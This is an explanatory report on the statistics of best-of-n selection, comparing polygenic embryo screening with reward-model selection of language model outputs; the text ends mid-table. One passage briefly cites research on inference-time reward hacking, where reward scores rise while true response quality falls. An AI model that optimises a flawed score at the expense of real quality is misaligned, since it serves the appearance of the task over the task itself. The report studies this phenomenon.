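# The limits of best-of-n selection on imperfect predictors, from embryo screening to reward models

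## Choosing one candidate out of several by an imperfect score

Best-of-n selection means drawing n candidates, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. It suits situations where producing another candidate is easier than improving an existing one, and where nobody can observe the quality that matters at the time of choice. Employers who rank applicants by a test do something similar, as do plant and animal breeders.

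This report covers two newer uses of this kind of selection. Fertility clinics can rank a couple's embryos by a genetic prediction of some adult trait and transfer the highest-ranked one to the womb. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, can have a model write several responses to one request, rank them with a second model and show the user only the top one. In both cases, the score only partly tracks what the chooser wants. That imperfection affects how much the chooser can gain, whether more candidates help, and what else the selection changes.

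Quantitative geneticists, who use statistics to study traits that many genes influence, worked out much of the relevant arithmetic for farm animals and crops. The arithmetic involves only scores, true values and the correlation between them. It therefore also applies to language models wherever its assumptions hold, and part of the interest is in finding where they do not.

### How a clinic ranks embryos

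In vitro fertilization (IVF) begins with hormones that make the ovaries ripen several eggs at once. The clinic collects the eggs, fertilizes them in the laboratory and lets the embryos grow. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024), an embryologist removes 5 to 10 cells from the embryo's outer layer five to seven days after fertilization, and a laboratory reads their DNA at positions across the whole genome. Because so few cells give an incomplete reading, software fills the gaps using the parents' DNA.

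The laboratory then computes a polygenic score, a weighted count of genetic variants that predicts a trait. The weights come from genome-wide association studies. In such a study researchers collect DNA and trait measurements from a very large group of people, often hundreds of thousands. They go through half a million to a million positions at which people differ by a single DNA letter, and estimate for each one how much the trait changes with every copy of a given letter. After dropping variants with negligible effects and variants that merely duplicate a neighbor, they add up the rest:

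score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Here xⱼ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the embryo carries at position j, and wⱼ is the estimated effect of one copy. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) puts the effect of a height-increasing variant at roughly 0.1 to 1 millimeter. If each copy of a variant adds half a millimeter, two copies add one millimeter to the predicted height.

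Embryos of the same couple get different scores because each inherits a random half of each parent's genome. Capalbo and colleagues estimate that the variance of the score (its average squared distance from the mean) can be half as large among one couple's embryos as in the whole population. Orchid, a US company that sells the screening, explains to its customers that the clinic transfers the embryo with the best score and can freeze the others for later use. When the score predicts a disease, the lowest score is the best.

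The usual assumption is that a clinic has five embryos to choose from. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, write that a typical cycle may produce 3 to 8 viable embryos, with a median of 5. They cite *Association between the number of eggs and live birth in IVF treatment*, in which Sunkara, Rittenberg and colleagues analyzed 400,135 British cycles from 1991 to 2008. But Sunkara and colleagues counted all embryos created, whatever their stage, and their range of 3 to 8 covers the middle half of cycles. Many embryos stop growing soon after they are created. According to *It Takes More Than One*, patient information from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, about half of fertilized eggs reach the transferable stage.

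*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports lower numbers from the records of a fertility hospital in Changsha, China. In 4,382 cycles with testing for chromosome errors, often because the woman was older, the hospital biopsied an average of 3.56 embryos and found 1.69 fit for transfer. In 416 cycles with testing for a single-gene disease, the averages were 4.69 and 3.11. Five is therefore a fair figure for a couple with good prospects but too high for many others. Even a perfect score can't help a couple choose if they have only one transferable embryo.

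### How a developer ranks responses

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield different responses, so a developer gets n candidates by running the model n times. The model that generates the candidates is called the reference model.

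A reward model supplies the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain how developers build one. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers take an already trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next token, and substitute a layer that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train this model so that its rewards fit the recorded preferences as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard account of paired comparisons:

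P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two responses. Under the formula, the chance that people prefer A is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Only the difference enters the formula, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt, which is how best-of-n uses it.

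The developer scores all n responses with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. A second language model can score the responses instead, and in mathematics or programming, a program can often check whether an answer is correct and score it 1 or 0.

### Accuracy and gain in a small example

Suppose a couple has five embryos and someone could know in advance how tall each would be as an adult.

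| Embryo | Score | Adult height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 170 cm |
| B | 1 | 174 cm |
| C | 4 | 176 cm |
| D | 5 | 178 cm |
| E | 3 | 182 cm |

In this example, the true value, which is what the chooser cares about, is height. The mean height is 176 cm. The standard deviation measures how widely the heights spread around the mean. The squares of the embryos' distances from the mean are 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36. Their average, the variance, is 16, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 4 cm.

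The accuracy of the score, r, is the correlation between the score and the true value among the candidates being compared. It is 1 if the score tracks the true value perfectly and 0 if the score carries no information about it. For these five embryos, r is about 0.5, so the score explains about a quarter (r²) of the variance in height.

The clinic transfers D, which grows to 178 cm, 2 cm above the average of the five. With a perfect score, the clinic would have chosen E, 6 cm above the average. The result for one batch of embryos depends a good deal on luck, so the gain is an average over many batches. It is the expected true value of the chosen candidate minus that of a candidate picked at random.

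An accuracy of 0.5 is close to that of a real score for height. The one Karavani and colleagues used explained 24.3% of the variance among the adults in their sample, so r was about 0.49. Their IQ score explained 4.3%, for an r of about 0.21. They estimated an average gain of about 2.5 cm or 2.5 IQ points for a couple with five embryos. However, these accuracies come from comparing people from different families, and a score can be less accurate between siblings, who are the only people a clinic would compare.

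The clinic in the example misses the tallest, which is also the normal result. The same research group looked at families with about ten children each, all already grown up. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the top height score was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

Calculations of the gain usually assume a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the gain rises in proportion to r and far more slowly with n. Polygenic scores are close to normally distributed because they add up many small contributions, but the rewards of a language model's responses, and the responses' real quality, may not follow a normal distribution.

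### Best-of-n, rejection sampling and fine-tuning

Rejection sampling, which is easily confused with best-of-n, keeps every candidate that passes a test set in advance. With a pass mark of 4, it would keep embryos C and D from the example, and the clinic would then choose between them at random, because the method ignores rank among candidates that pass. The number that pass varies from batch to batch and can be zero.

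Both rules have been offered for choosing embryos. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) compares them. Under "high-risk exclusion", the clinic excludes embryos with extreme disease scores and picks at random among the rest, which is rejection sampling. Under "lowest-risk prioritization", it picks the embryo with the lowest score, which is best-of-n. The choice of rule matters a great deal to how useful screening is, as the paper's title suggests.

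In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples responses to many prompts, keeps the ones that score well, and trains the language model further on those. This changes the model's parameters, so a single draw afterward is more likely to resemble a response that the selection would have kept. Best-of-n generates n responses every time somebody enters a prompt, while fine-tuning moves the extra computation into training. Researchers often call this method "rejection sampling" too, even when it selects responses by best-of-n, so a reader who meets the phrase has to check whether any training followed the selection.

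Embryo screening has no equivalent for a single couple, because transferring an embryo doesn't change the parents' genomes, and their next cycle draws from the same distribution as the last. Livestock breeding is a closer counterpart, because the selected animals become the parents of the next generation.

### Where the two cases correspond and where they part

| | Embryo screening | Language model |
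|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | the two parents | the prompt and the reference model |
| Candidate | embryo | response |
| Score | polygenic score | reward model's output |
| True value | adult trait | real quality of the response |

Embryo screening and selection by a reward model share a statistical form but no mechanism. A result about one applies to the other only to the extent that the same assumptions about scores and true values hold for both.

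The most obvious difference is how large n can be. A couple who want more than the first few embryos need another round of hormones and egg collection, while a developer can draw thousands of responses if they are willing to pay for the computing time. What happens at very large n therefore matters in practice only to the developer.

It also takes much longer to learn whether the choice was a good one with embryos than with language models. Capalbo and colleagues judge controlled trials of embryo screening impossible because the health outcomes would take many decades to appear. Researchers use substitutes instead. Karavani and colleagues combined a mathematical model, artificial embryo genomes simulated from the DNA of real adults, and data from 28 families of grown siblings, treating each family's siblings as embryos from a single cycle. With a language model, a researcher can check a mathematical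 answer in moments and repeat the selection at any n, so direct experiments on best-of-n are much easier to run.

That advantage shrinks where no automatic check exists. Anyone can measure height with a ruler, but people disagree about whether a response is helpful or has the right tone. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between judges, and point out that automatic checks capture only a narrow notion of quality. If the judges were easy to mislead, a reward model could predict their preferences very well and still be a poor guide to quality.

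### Origins and present use

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published an early calculation of how much embryo selection might raise intelligence. Companies have offered polygenic screening of embryos since 2019, according to Lencz and colleagues. In 2024 Capalbo and colleagues counted three providers, all in the United States and all screening only for disease risk. Genomic Prediction charged about $1,000 per embryo and had served a few hundred couples at most; Orchid charged $2,500.

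Commercial embryo screening has since expanded. Porneso, writing in September 2026, lists Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid, and describes scores for height and IQ as well as disease. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus advertises predictions of height, body mass index and intelligence. Fertility clinics do not provide the screening as part of standard care. Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz (2026) note in *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* that the companies market it directly to prospective patients.

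Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with language models in 2020 in work on summarizing text, and Nakano and colleagues used it in 2021 with a model that answered questions using a web browser. In 2026, Liu and colleagues cited both and presented the method as one of three main extensions of training on human feedback. It requires no extra training, and a developer can add it to almost any model, including one already trained on human preferences. Its users are harder to count than the customers of four companies, because developers need not release the losing responses, and a person who reads the winner cannot tell whether it was the only draft or the best of a hundred.

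## How the gain depends on the number of candidates and the accuracy of the score

The average gain from picking the top-scoring candidate depends on how many candidates there are, how accurate the score is, and how much the candidates differ in true value. If the scores follow a normal distribution and true value rises in a straight line with the score, the gain is the product of the three:

gain = i(n) × r × σ

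The selection intensity, i(n), is the average distance of the highest of n scores above the mean, in standard deviations of the score. As before, r is the accuracy of the score, and σ is the standard deviation of the true value, both for the candidates being compared.

### Deriving the formula

Take a single candidate whose score lies z standard deviations above the mean. A regression line gives the average true value of all candidates with that score:

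expected true value = mean + r × σ × z

The slope contains r because an imperfect score captures only part of the variation in the outcome. In the earlier example of five embryos, r was 0.5 and σ was 4 cm, so an embryo scoring one standard deviation above the mean should grow about 2 cm taller than average. With a perfect score, the expected difference would be 4 cm.

When the chooser takes the highest of n scores, the winner's true value may fall above or below the line. These errors average out to zero because the line gives the average true value at every score and the chooser uses only the score. The winner's expected true value is therefore the height of the line at the winner's average score, i(n). Subtracting the mean gives an expected gain of i(n) × r × σ. For five embryos like those in the example, this is 1.16 × 0.5 × 4, or 2.3 cm.

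The true values need not follow a normal distribution, but the line must stay straight up to the highest winning scores. This is a stronger assumption for the best of 10,000 responses than for the best of five embryos. As long as it holds and r is positive, another candidate can only raise the expected gain.

### The number of candidates

The value of i(n) comes from an integral over the normal distribution:

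i(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the standard normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral averages the possible values of the largest draw, weighting each by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it.

| Candidates (n) | i(n) | Gain relative to 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
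| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.11 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.50 |

A second candidate adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

Each additional candidate adds less to the expected gain than the one before, for two reasons. First, a new candidate helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, which becomes less likely as their number grows. The 11th candidate has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best so far, and the 101st has a 1 in 101 chance. Second, when a new candidate does beat the others, it tends to do so by a smaller margin. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online essay that Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, makes both points about embryos.

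For large n, the expected highest score among n candidates grows roughly as the square root of ln n. The chance that a normal draw is more than x standard deviations above the mean falls off roughly as e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n), the level that about one candidate in n would exceed. The approximation is crude at realistic sizes (it gives 2.15 for ten candidates, where the true value is 1.54), but it shows why multiplying the number of candidates by ten raises the gain so little.

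### Why one couple's embryos differ less than strangers do

Researchers usually report r and σ for a population of unrelated people, while a clinic compares siblings. Karavani and colleagues derive the correction for this difference from how parents pass on their DNA. The father has two copies of any stretch of the genome and gives each embryo one of them at random. Two embryos therefore receive the same copy from him half the time, and the same is true of the mother, so the covariance between two siblings' scores is half the variance of the score in the population.

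This makes it possible to split each embryo's score into a family part and an individual part, each with half the population variance. The family part is identical for all of a couple's embryos, so it can't affect their ranking. Only the individual part can, and its standard deviation is √½, or about 0.71, of the population figure. With r and σ measured in the population, the formula for embryos becomes:

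gain = i(n) × 0.71 × r × σ

Siblings also differ less than strangers in the trait itself, but the formula already accounts for that. Karavani and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 6 cm for height within each sex and a heritability (the share of the variance due to genes) of 80%. Under their model, the standard deviation among siblings is about 4.6 cm, and a score with an accuracy of 0.49 among strangers has an accuracy of 0.45 among siblings. Multiplying 0.45 by 4.6 gives 2.1 cm, the same as 0.71 × 0.49 × 6.

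The correction assumes that a given difference in score predicts the same difference in height between siblings as between strangers, and that people do not choose partners who resemble them genetically. If they do, their embryos vary less than the model predicts, so Karavani and colleagues call their results an upper bound.

### The test on simulated embryos

Karavani and colleagues tested the model on their simulated embryos. They used DNA from 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples in a longevity study for height, and from 919 young Greek men in a study of air force conscripts for IQ. They kept the real couples together in some runs and paired people at random in others. The Greek sample contained no couples, so they simulated embryos from random pairs of men.

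For each parent, a program swapped segments between the two copies of each chromosome at random points, as happens when eggs and sperm form, and passed on one of the recombined copies. The researchers simulated 10 or 50 embryos per couple this way. They computed each embryo's polygenic score with weights from genome-wide association studies of about 700,000 people for height and 234,569 for intelligence, then converted the score into predicted centimeters or IQ points.

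With ten embryos per couple, Karavani and colleagues found an average gain of about 3 cm or 3 IQ points, up from about 2.5 of either with five. The equal numbers are a coincidence of units. As Carmi Lab points out, 2.5 cm is about 40% of a standard deviation in height, while 2.5 IQ points are about 15% of one in IQ. With the accuracies given earlier, 0.49 for height and 0.21 for IQ, the formula gives similar results:

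| | Height, 5 embryos | Height, 10 embryos | IQ, 5 embryos | IQ, 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2.4 cm | 3.2 cm | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Simulated embryos | about 2.5 cm | about 3 cm | about 2.5 points | about 3 points |

The researchers also varied the score's accuracy, starting with a weak height score built from chromosome 1 alone and adding chromosomes one at a time until it included all 22 non-sex chromosomes. The gain grew with the square root of the variance explained, as the model predicts. The results were the same for real couples and random pairs, so any tendency to marry people of similar height had no visible effect in this sample.

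The gain in predicted height from choosing among ten embryos varied between couples from 1 to 6 cm, depending on the parents' genomes and on which half of each parent's genome each embryo inherited.

These gains are all predicted. Simulated embryos have no adult heights to measure, so the simulation can confirm how much siblings' scores differ and the effect of choosing the highest, but the accuracy of the score has to be assumed. Predictions could be compared with measured heights only in the 28 families of grown siblings.

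### Does a hundredfold increase in embryos add 70% or double the gain?

Karavani and colleagues write that even 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of 10. The table above gives 2.1. The difference comes from a shortcut that they use in place of the exact i(n):

gain ≈ 0.77 × r × σ × √(ln n)

Under this formula, the gain from 1,000 embryos is √(ln 1,000 / ln 10) = √3, or 1.73, times the gain from 10. But the formula uses a constant coefficient of 0.77, which the researchers chose because it gave the best fit for n between 1 and 50. The true coefficient rises with n, from about 0.72 at 10 embryos to 0.87 at 1,000, so the formula overstates the gain from a handful of embryos and understates it for very many.

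Their supplement gives a more accurate formula, based on extreme-value statistics, that puts the ratio at about 2.0. An independent simulation also gives about 2.0. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a blog post, repeats the calculation for years of schooling. It estimates that selecting from ten embryos adds about ten months, and that adding another ten months would take 1,000 embryos.

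Carmi Lab's summary for the public says that the gain would not double even with hundreds of embryos, which may be based on the same shortcut. Starting from the five embryos the summary assumes, the shortcut implies that doubling the gain would take 625 embryos, while the exact values give about 60. No clinic can obtain 60 embryos from one cycle either, so the practical conclusion for couples still holds. The shortcut would be unreliable for anyone choosing among thousands of candidates.

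### A better score or more candidates

The gain is proportional to r, the square root of the variance explained, so quadrupling the variance explained doubles the gain. Doubling the gain by adding candidates instead requires going from 10 to nearly 600, and even 1,000 candidates give only slightly more than double the gain from 10.

A more accurate score multiplies the gain by the same factor at every n, so it helps even couples with few embryos. With three embryos, the IQ score that Karavani and colleagues used yields a gain of about 1.9 points. A score explaining 33% of the variance would raise that to 5.2 points, and the couple would need more than 60 embryos to gain as much with the old score. Once the better score exists, every couple can use it. Branwen argues that accuracy matters little when embryos are few, because the best of three is rarely far above average, which limits what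 even a perfect score can do. That limit is real, but the argument understates how much a better score helps.

Accuracy has diminishing returns of its own, however. Karavani and colleagues project it with a standard approximation:

r² = h² / (1 + M / (N × h²))

In the formula, N is the number of people in the association study, M is the effective number of separate genetic markers, and h² is the share of the trait's variance that the measured variants could explain if the study were infinitely large. The estimates of h² are 48% for height and 19% for IQ. As N grows, r² rises toward h², its upper limit.

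The genetic predictor for height is already fairly close to its limit. A study of ten million people, about 14 times as many as in 2019, would raise the gain from ten embryos from about 3 cm to 4.5 cm. A study of the same size would roughly double the gain for IQ, to about 7 points, because the early IQ predictors were far below their ceiling. Sequencing the whole genome would raise the ceiling by including rare variants. With tens of millions of people sequenced, the gain in height could reach about 5.5 cm.

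### Why some estimates are much larger

Others have estimated much larger IQ gains. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom calculated what selection could do if scores became good enough. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results, describes a simulation of ten million couples in which choosing the best of ten embryos raised IQ by an average of 11.5 points.

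Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos, which gives a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 points. The standard deviation would be 7.5 if half the variance in IQ were genetic and the score captured all of that genetic variance. Karavani and colleagues likewise attribute the large gain to the assumption that a score can explain all of the heritability.

Branwen's upper bound on the gain from selecting among ten embryos is about 9 points. It assumes a hypothetical score that captures all the variance in intelligence test results that common genetic variants account for, estimated to be at least 33% of the total. With the best score available in 2016, Branwen estimated a gain of about 3 points.

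*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a lower ceiling on the gain, about 6 IQ points. It bases this on a comparison of siblings in which common genetic variants explained only 14% of the variance in IQ. Sibling estimates are the relevant ones for embryos because they exclude differences between families that merely correlate with genetic differences, such as the home the parents provide.

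| Estimate for IQ, 10 embryos | Variance explained | Published gain | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper bound | 33% | 9 points | 9.4 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, upper bound | 14% | 6 points | 6.1 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 points | 3.4 points |

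All four estimates follow from the same formula with the same i(n). They differ mainly in the accuracy they assume for current or future scores, and hardly at all in how they calculate the effect of selection at a given accuracy.

The choice of baseline can inflate a number too. *Choose the best of your virtual children* mentions a gap of 23 IQ points between the brightest and the dimmest of ten siblings. That is twice the 11.5-point gap between the brightest and the mean, because the lowest of ten normal draws is, on average, as far below the mean as the highest is above it. The fair comparison is with a random embryo, since that is what a couple would get without selection.

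Scores for cognitive ability have improved since these estimates appeared. By 2026 the within-family correlation had reached about 0.45, after correction for the noise in short cognitive tests. This figure is on the population scale, meaning that a difference of one population standard deviation in score between siblings is associated with a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in ability, so the factor of 0.71 still applies. By this report's calculation, the gain is about 5.5 IQ points from five embryos and 7.3 from ten.

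The corrected gain is roughly what Karavani and colleagues expected from a study of ten million people, and it is above the 6-point ceiling. The correction for test noise explains much of this. Without it, the correlation is about 0.36, and selecting the best of ten embryos gains 5.8 points. The corrected figure better estimates the gain in a child's underlying ability, while the uncorrected figure better estimates the gain in the child's score on a short test.

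### Embryos that never become a child

These calculations all assume that the chosen embryo will be born, but many embryos are not. Karavani and colleagues cite data in which 35% of embryos had the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman was 35, and 60% when she was 40. Clinics do not usually transfer such embryos, and some of the normal ones fail to implant or end in miscarriage.

When a transfer fails, a couple can try the embryo with the next-highest score. If an embryo's chance of survival is unrelated to its score, the child eventually born comes from the highest-scoring embryo capable of live birth. Capalbo and colleagues therefore point out that n in the published models is more realistically the number of live births that one egg collection could produce.

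The calculation below shows the effect for a couple with five tested embryos. The number that could be born varies by chance, so the calculation averages i(n) over the possible numbers, leaving out cycles with none. The last row assumes, for illustration, that half of the chromosomally normal embryos would fail after transfer.

| Five tested embryos | Average i(n) | Height, 2019 score | Cognitive ability, 2026 score |
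|---|---|---|---|
| All could be born | 1.16 | 2.4 cm | 5.5 points |
| Woman aged 35, 35% abnormal | 0.85 | 1.8 cm | 4.0 points |
| Woman aged 40, 60% abnormal | 0.52 | 1.1 cm | 2.5 points |
| Woman aged 35, half of normal embryos also fail | 0.42 | 0.9 cm | 2.0 points |

At 35, chromosome errors alone reduce five embryos to the equivalent of three. At 40, the couple gains slightly less than they would from choosing between two sound embryos. The table still overstates the gain for older women, who often have fewer than five embryos to test.

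Branwen modeled the whole IVF process, including the number of eggs, chromosome errors, damage from freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, with data from two groups of patients. The expected gain fell from about 3 IQ points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. A couple who want a second child from the same batch can expect an even smaller gain for that child, because the best embryo is already gone. Even if all five embryos could be born, the second-highest score averages only 0.50 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the highest.

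A couple can add embryos by repeating the egg collection, but each round is invasive and expensive, and the woman is a little older each time. Branwen discusses growing eggs from stem cells in the laboratory, which might supply hundreds of embryos. Losing the top few would then hardly matter, since the fourth- or fifth-best of 500 is nearly as good as the best. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues judged the technique far from use in human reproduction.

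Branwen suggests that selection on this scale could gain one to two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 IQ points. The lower end is plausible, because i(n) is about 3.04 for 500 embryos, so a score explaining 33% of the variance would gain about 1.2 standard deviations. Gaining two standard deviations in a single round would require a score that explains 87% of the variance in IQ, more than the 60 to 80% that Karavani and colleagues assume genes account for in total.

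## What extra samples buy from a language model

The gain formula from the previous section assumes that scores are normally distributed and that true value increases linearly with them. Reward model scores may not meet either assumption, so ranks are often easier to work with for language models.

### The distribution of the winning response

Let u be the share of the reference model's responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response. A response at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would write. For a single random response, all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative gives the density of the winner's percentile:

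density = n × uⁿ⁻¹

A single draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so the formula also gives the factor by which selection changes each response's probability. With ten candidates, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 9 times as likely as before, and the median response becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. No response can become more than n times as likely, and a response that the reference model would never write stays impossible.

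The win rate is the probability that the selected response beats one fresh response from the reference model. If the score ranks responses perfectly and there are no ties, the win rate is n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses, select the best of the first n and keep the last as the opponent. Each response is equally likely to be the best of all n + 1, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

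An imperfect score wins less often. The third column below assumes an accuracy of 0.5 and a joint normal distribution of score and quality.

| Candidates (n) | Win rate, perfect score | Win rate, r = 0.5 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 58% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 91% | 71% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 99% | 83% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 89% | 5.91 |

Picking the top of a thousand candidates with the weaker score works slightly less well than picking the top of ten with a perfect score. The same arithmetic applies to embryos. At the sibling accuracy of 0.45 for height given earlier, the top-scoring of five embryos would grow taller than an additional sibling of the same sex about 65% of the time, compared with 83% for a perfect score.

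### How far selection moves the responses

The last column measures how much selection changes the model's output as a whole. Developers watch this number because a small change suggests that the model has kept its other abilities. The KL divergence is the average, over selected responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each one. For best-of-n, that is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The winner's ln u averages −1/n, so:

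KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Once n is large, each tenfold increase shifts the distribution of responses by about 2.3 more nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The size of the shift doesn't depend on the accuracy of the score, so ranking responses by a number unrelated to quality would move the distribution just as far without improving the responses.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the good response rises from 1/2 toward 1. It can at most double, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula, however, gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with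 n.

The formula fails here because it assumes the n responses all differ. Once responses start repeating, further draws change little. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a long essay, δ is tiny, so the error is negligible at any practical n. For short factual questions such as the capital of France, they found the formula already loose at about 20 samples from Gemma 9B, a small Google model.

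Ties also lower the win rate, so n/(n + 1) is an upper bound too. In the two-response example, the win rate can't exceed 75%, because half the time the opponent is also the good response. Published curves that plot quality against the formula's KL divergence make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is, because the formula overstates how far the responses have moved.

### Why the expected score grows with the square root of KL

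The previous section showed that the expected highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n). For large n, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so the expected score grows roughly as the square root of the divergence.

A second argument gives the constant. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of each response by e^(λz), where z is its score in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this reweighting raises their mean by λ, leaves their spread unchanged and produces a KL divergence of λ²/2 nats from the original distribution. The mean score therefore rises by √(2 × KL), the most that any reweighting can achieve at that divergence. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates such a reweighting, with λ close to √(2 ln n).

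For ten candidates, the divergence is 1.40, so the score can rise by at most √(2 × 1.40), or 1.67 standard deviations. Best-of-n raises it by 1.54. For 1,000 candidates, the maximum is 3.44 and best-of-n reaches 3.24. In both cases, best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible rise. Doubling the rise takes about four times the divergence. As long as the straight-line assumption holds, the gain in true value is the rise in score, in standard deviations, multiplied by r and σ.

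### Close to the best possible trade

The comparison with the ceiling depended on normally distributed rewards. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) did a similar analysis for win rates, which depend only on how responses rank. They found the reweighting of the reference model's responses that gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower and c increases with the allowed divergence.

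Best-of-n multiplies a response's original probability by nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. It wins almost as often against the original model as the optimal method with the same divergence from that model. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal method about 67.6%. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) similarly shows that, in the limit of large n, best-of-n approaches the distribution with the highest expected reward at a given divergence.

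A developer who trains a model on the same reward can therefore improve on best-of-n by less than one percentage point of win rate at equal divergence.

These results assume that the goal is a higher score. Gui and colleagues define the better response as the one with the higher reward. In their experiments, they took an existing reward model as the ground truth and relabeled the human preferences in their data to agree with it. Their theorem shows that best-of-n raises a score efficiently, but it doesn't cover scores that measure quality inaccurately. With such a score, true quality can fall while the score still rises, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

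### Having a good answer and finding it

When each response is either right or wrong, best-of-n selection fails if none of the n responses is right, or if at least one is right but the score ranks a wrong one highest. Coverage, also called pass@n, is the share of problems for which at least one of the n responses is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that is 63% with 100 attempts and almost 100% with 1,000.

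Coverage is the share of problems that would be solved if a perfect score selected among the samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the "generation-verification gap" as the difference between coverage and the share of problems actually solved after selection.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a wide gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. The study drew 10,000 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response, from 82.9% to 98.44%. The study also tested three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one with the highest reward, and a vote weighted by reward. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy was from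 40.50% to 41.41%.

A vote levels off because more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the rarer correct responses can't outvote it. Selection with the reward model levelled off because the extra samples included responses with higher rewards, but those responses were hardly any likelier to be right. The gain formula assumes a linear relationship between reward and correctness, which had become nearly flat at the highest rewards.

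High coverage could have been misleading if the model had reached many correct answers by lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct responses to easier, grade-school problems by hand and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, so a better selector would have had valid reasoning to detect.

The gap largely disappears when a program can check the answer. An open model solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. A bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the project's tests. The tests were also flawed, but they could detect a rare success, which the reward model could not.

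### Measurements on newer models

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, repeated this kind of measurement with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They took 186 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics competitions and drew 80 responses to each from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and from OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. Qwen3.6 also judged the responses. It read them one at a time, without the correct answer, and rated each on its understanding of the problem, its reasoning and the support for its conclusion.

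| Model | At least one of 80 correct | Selected response correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
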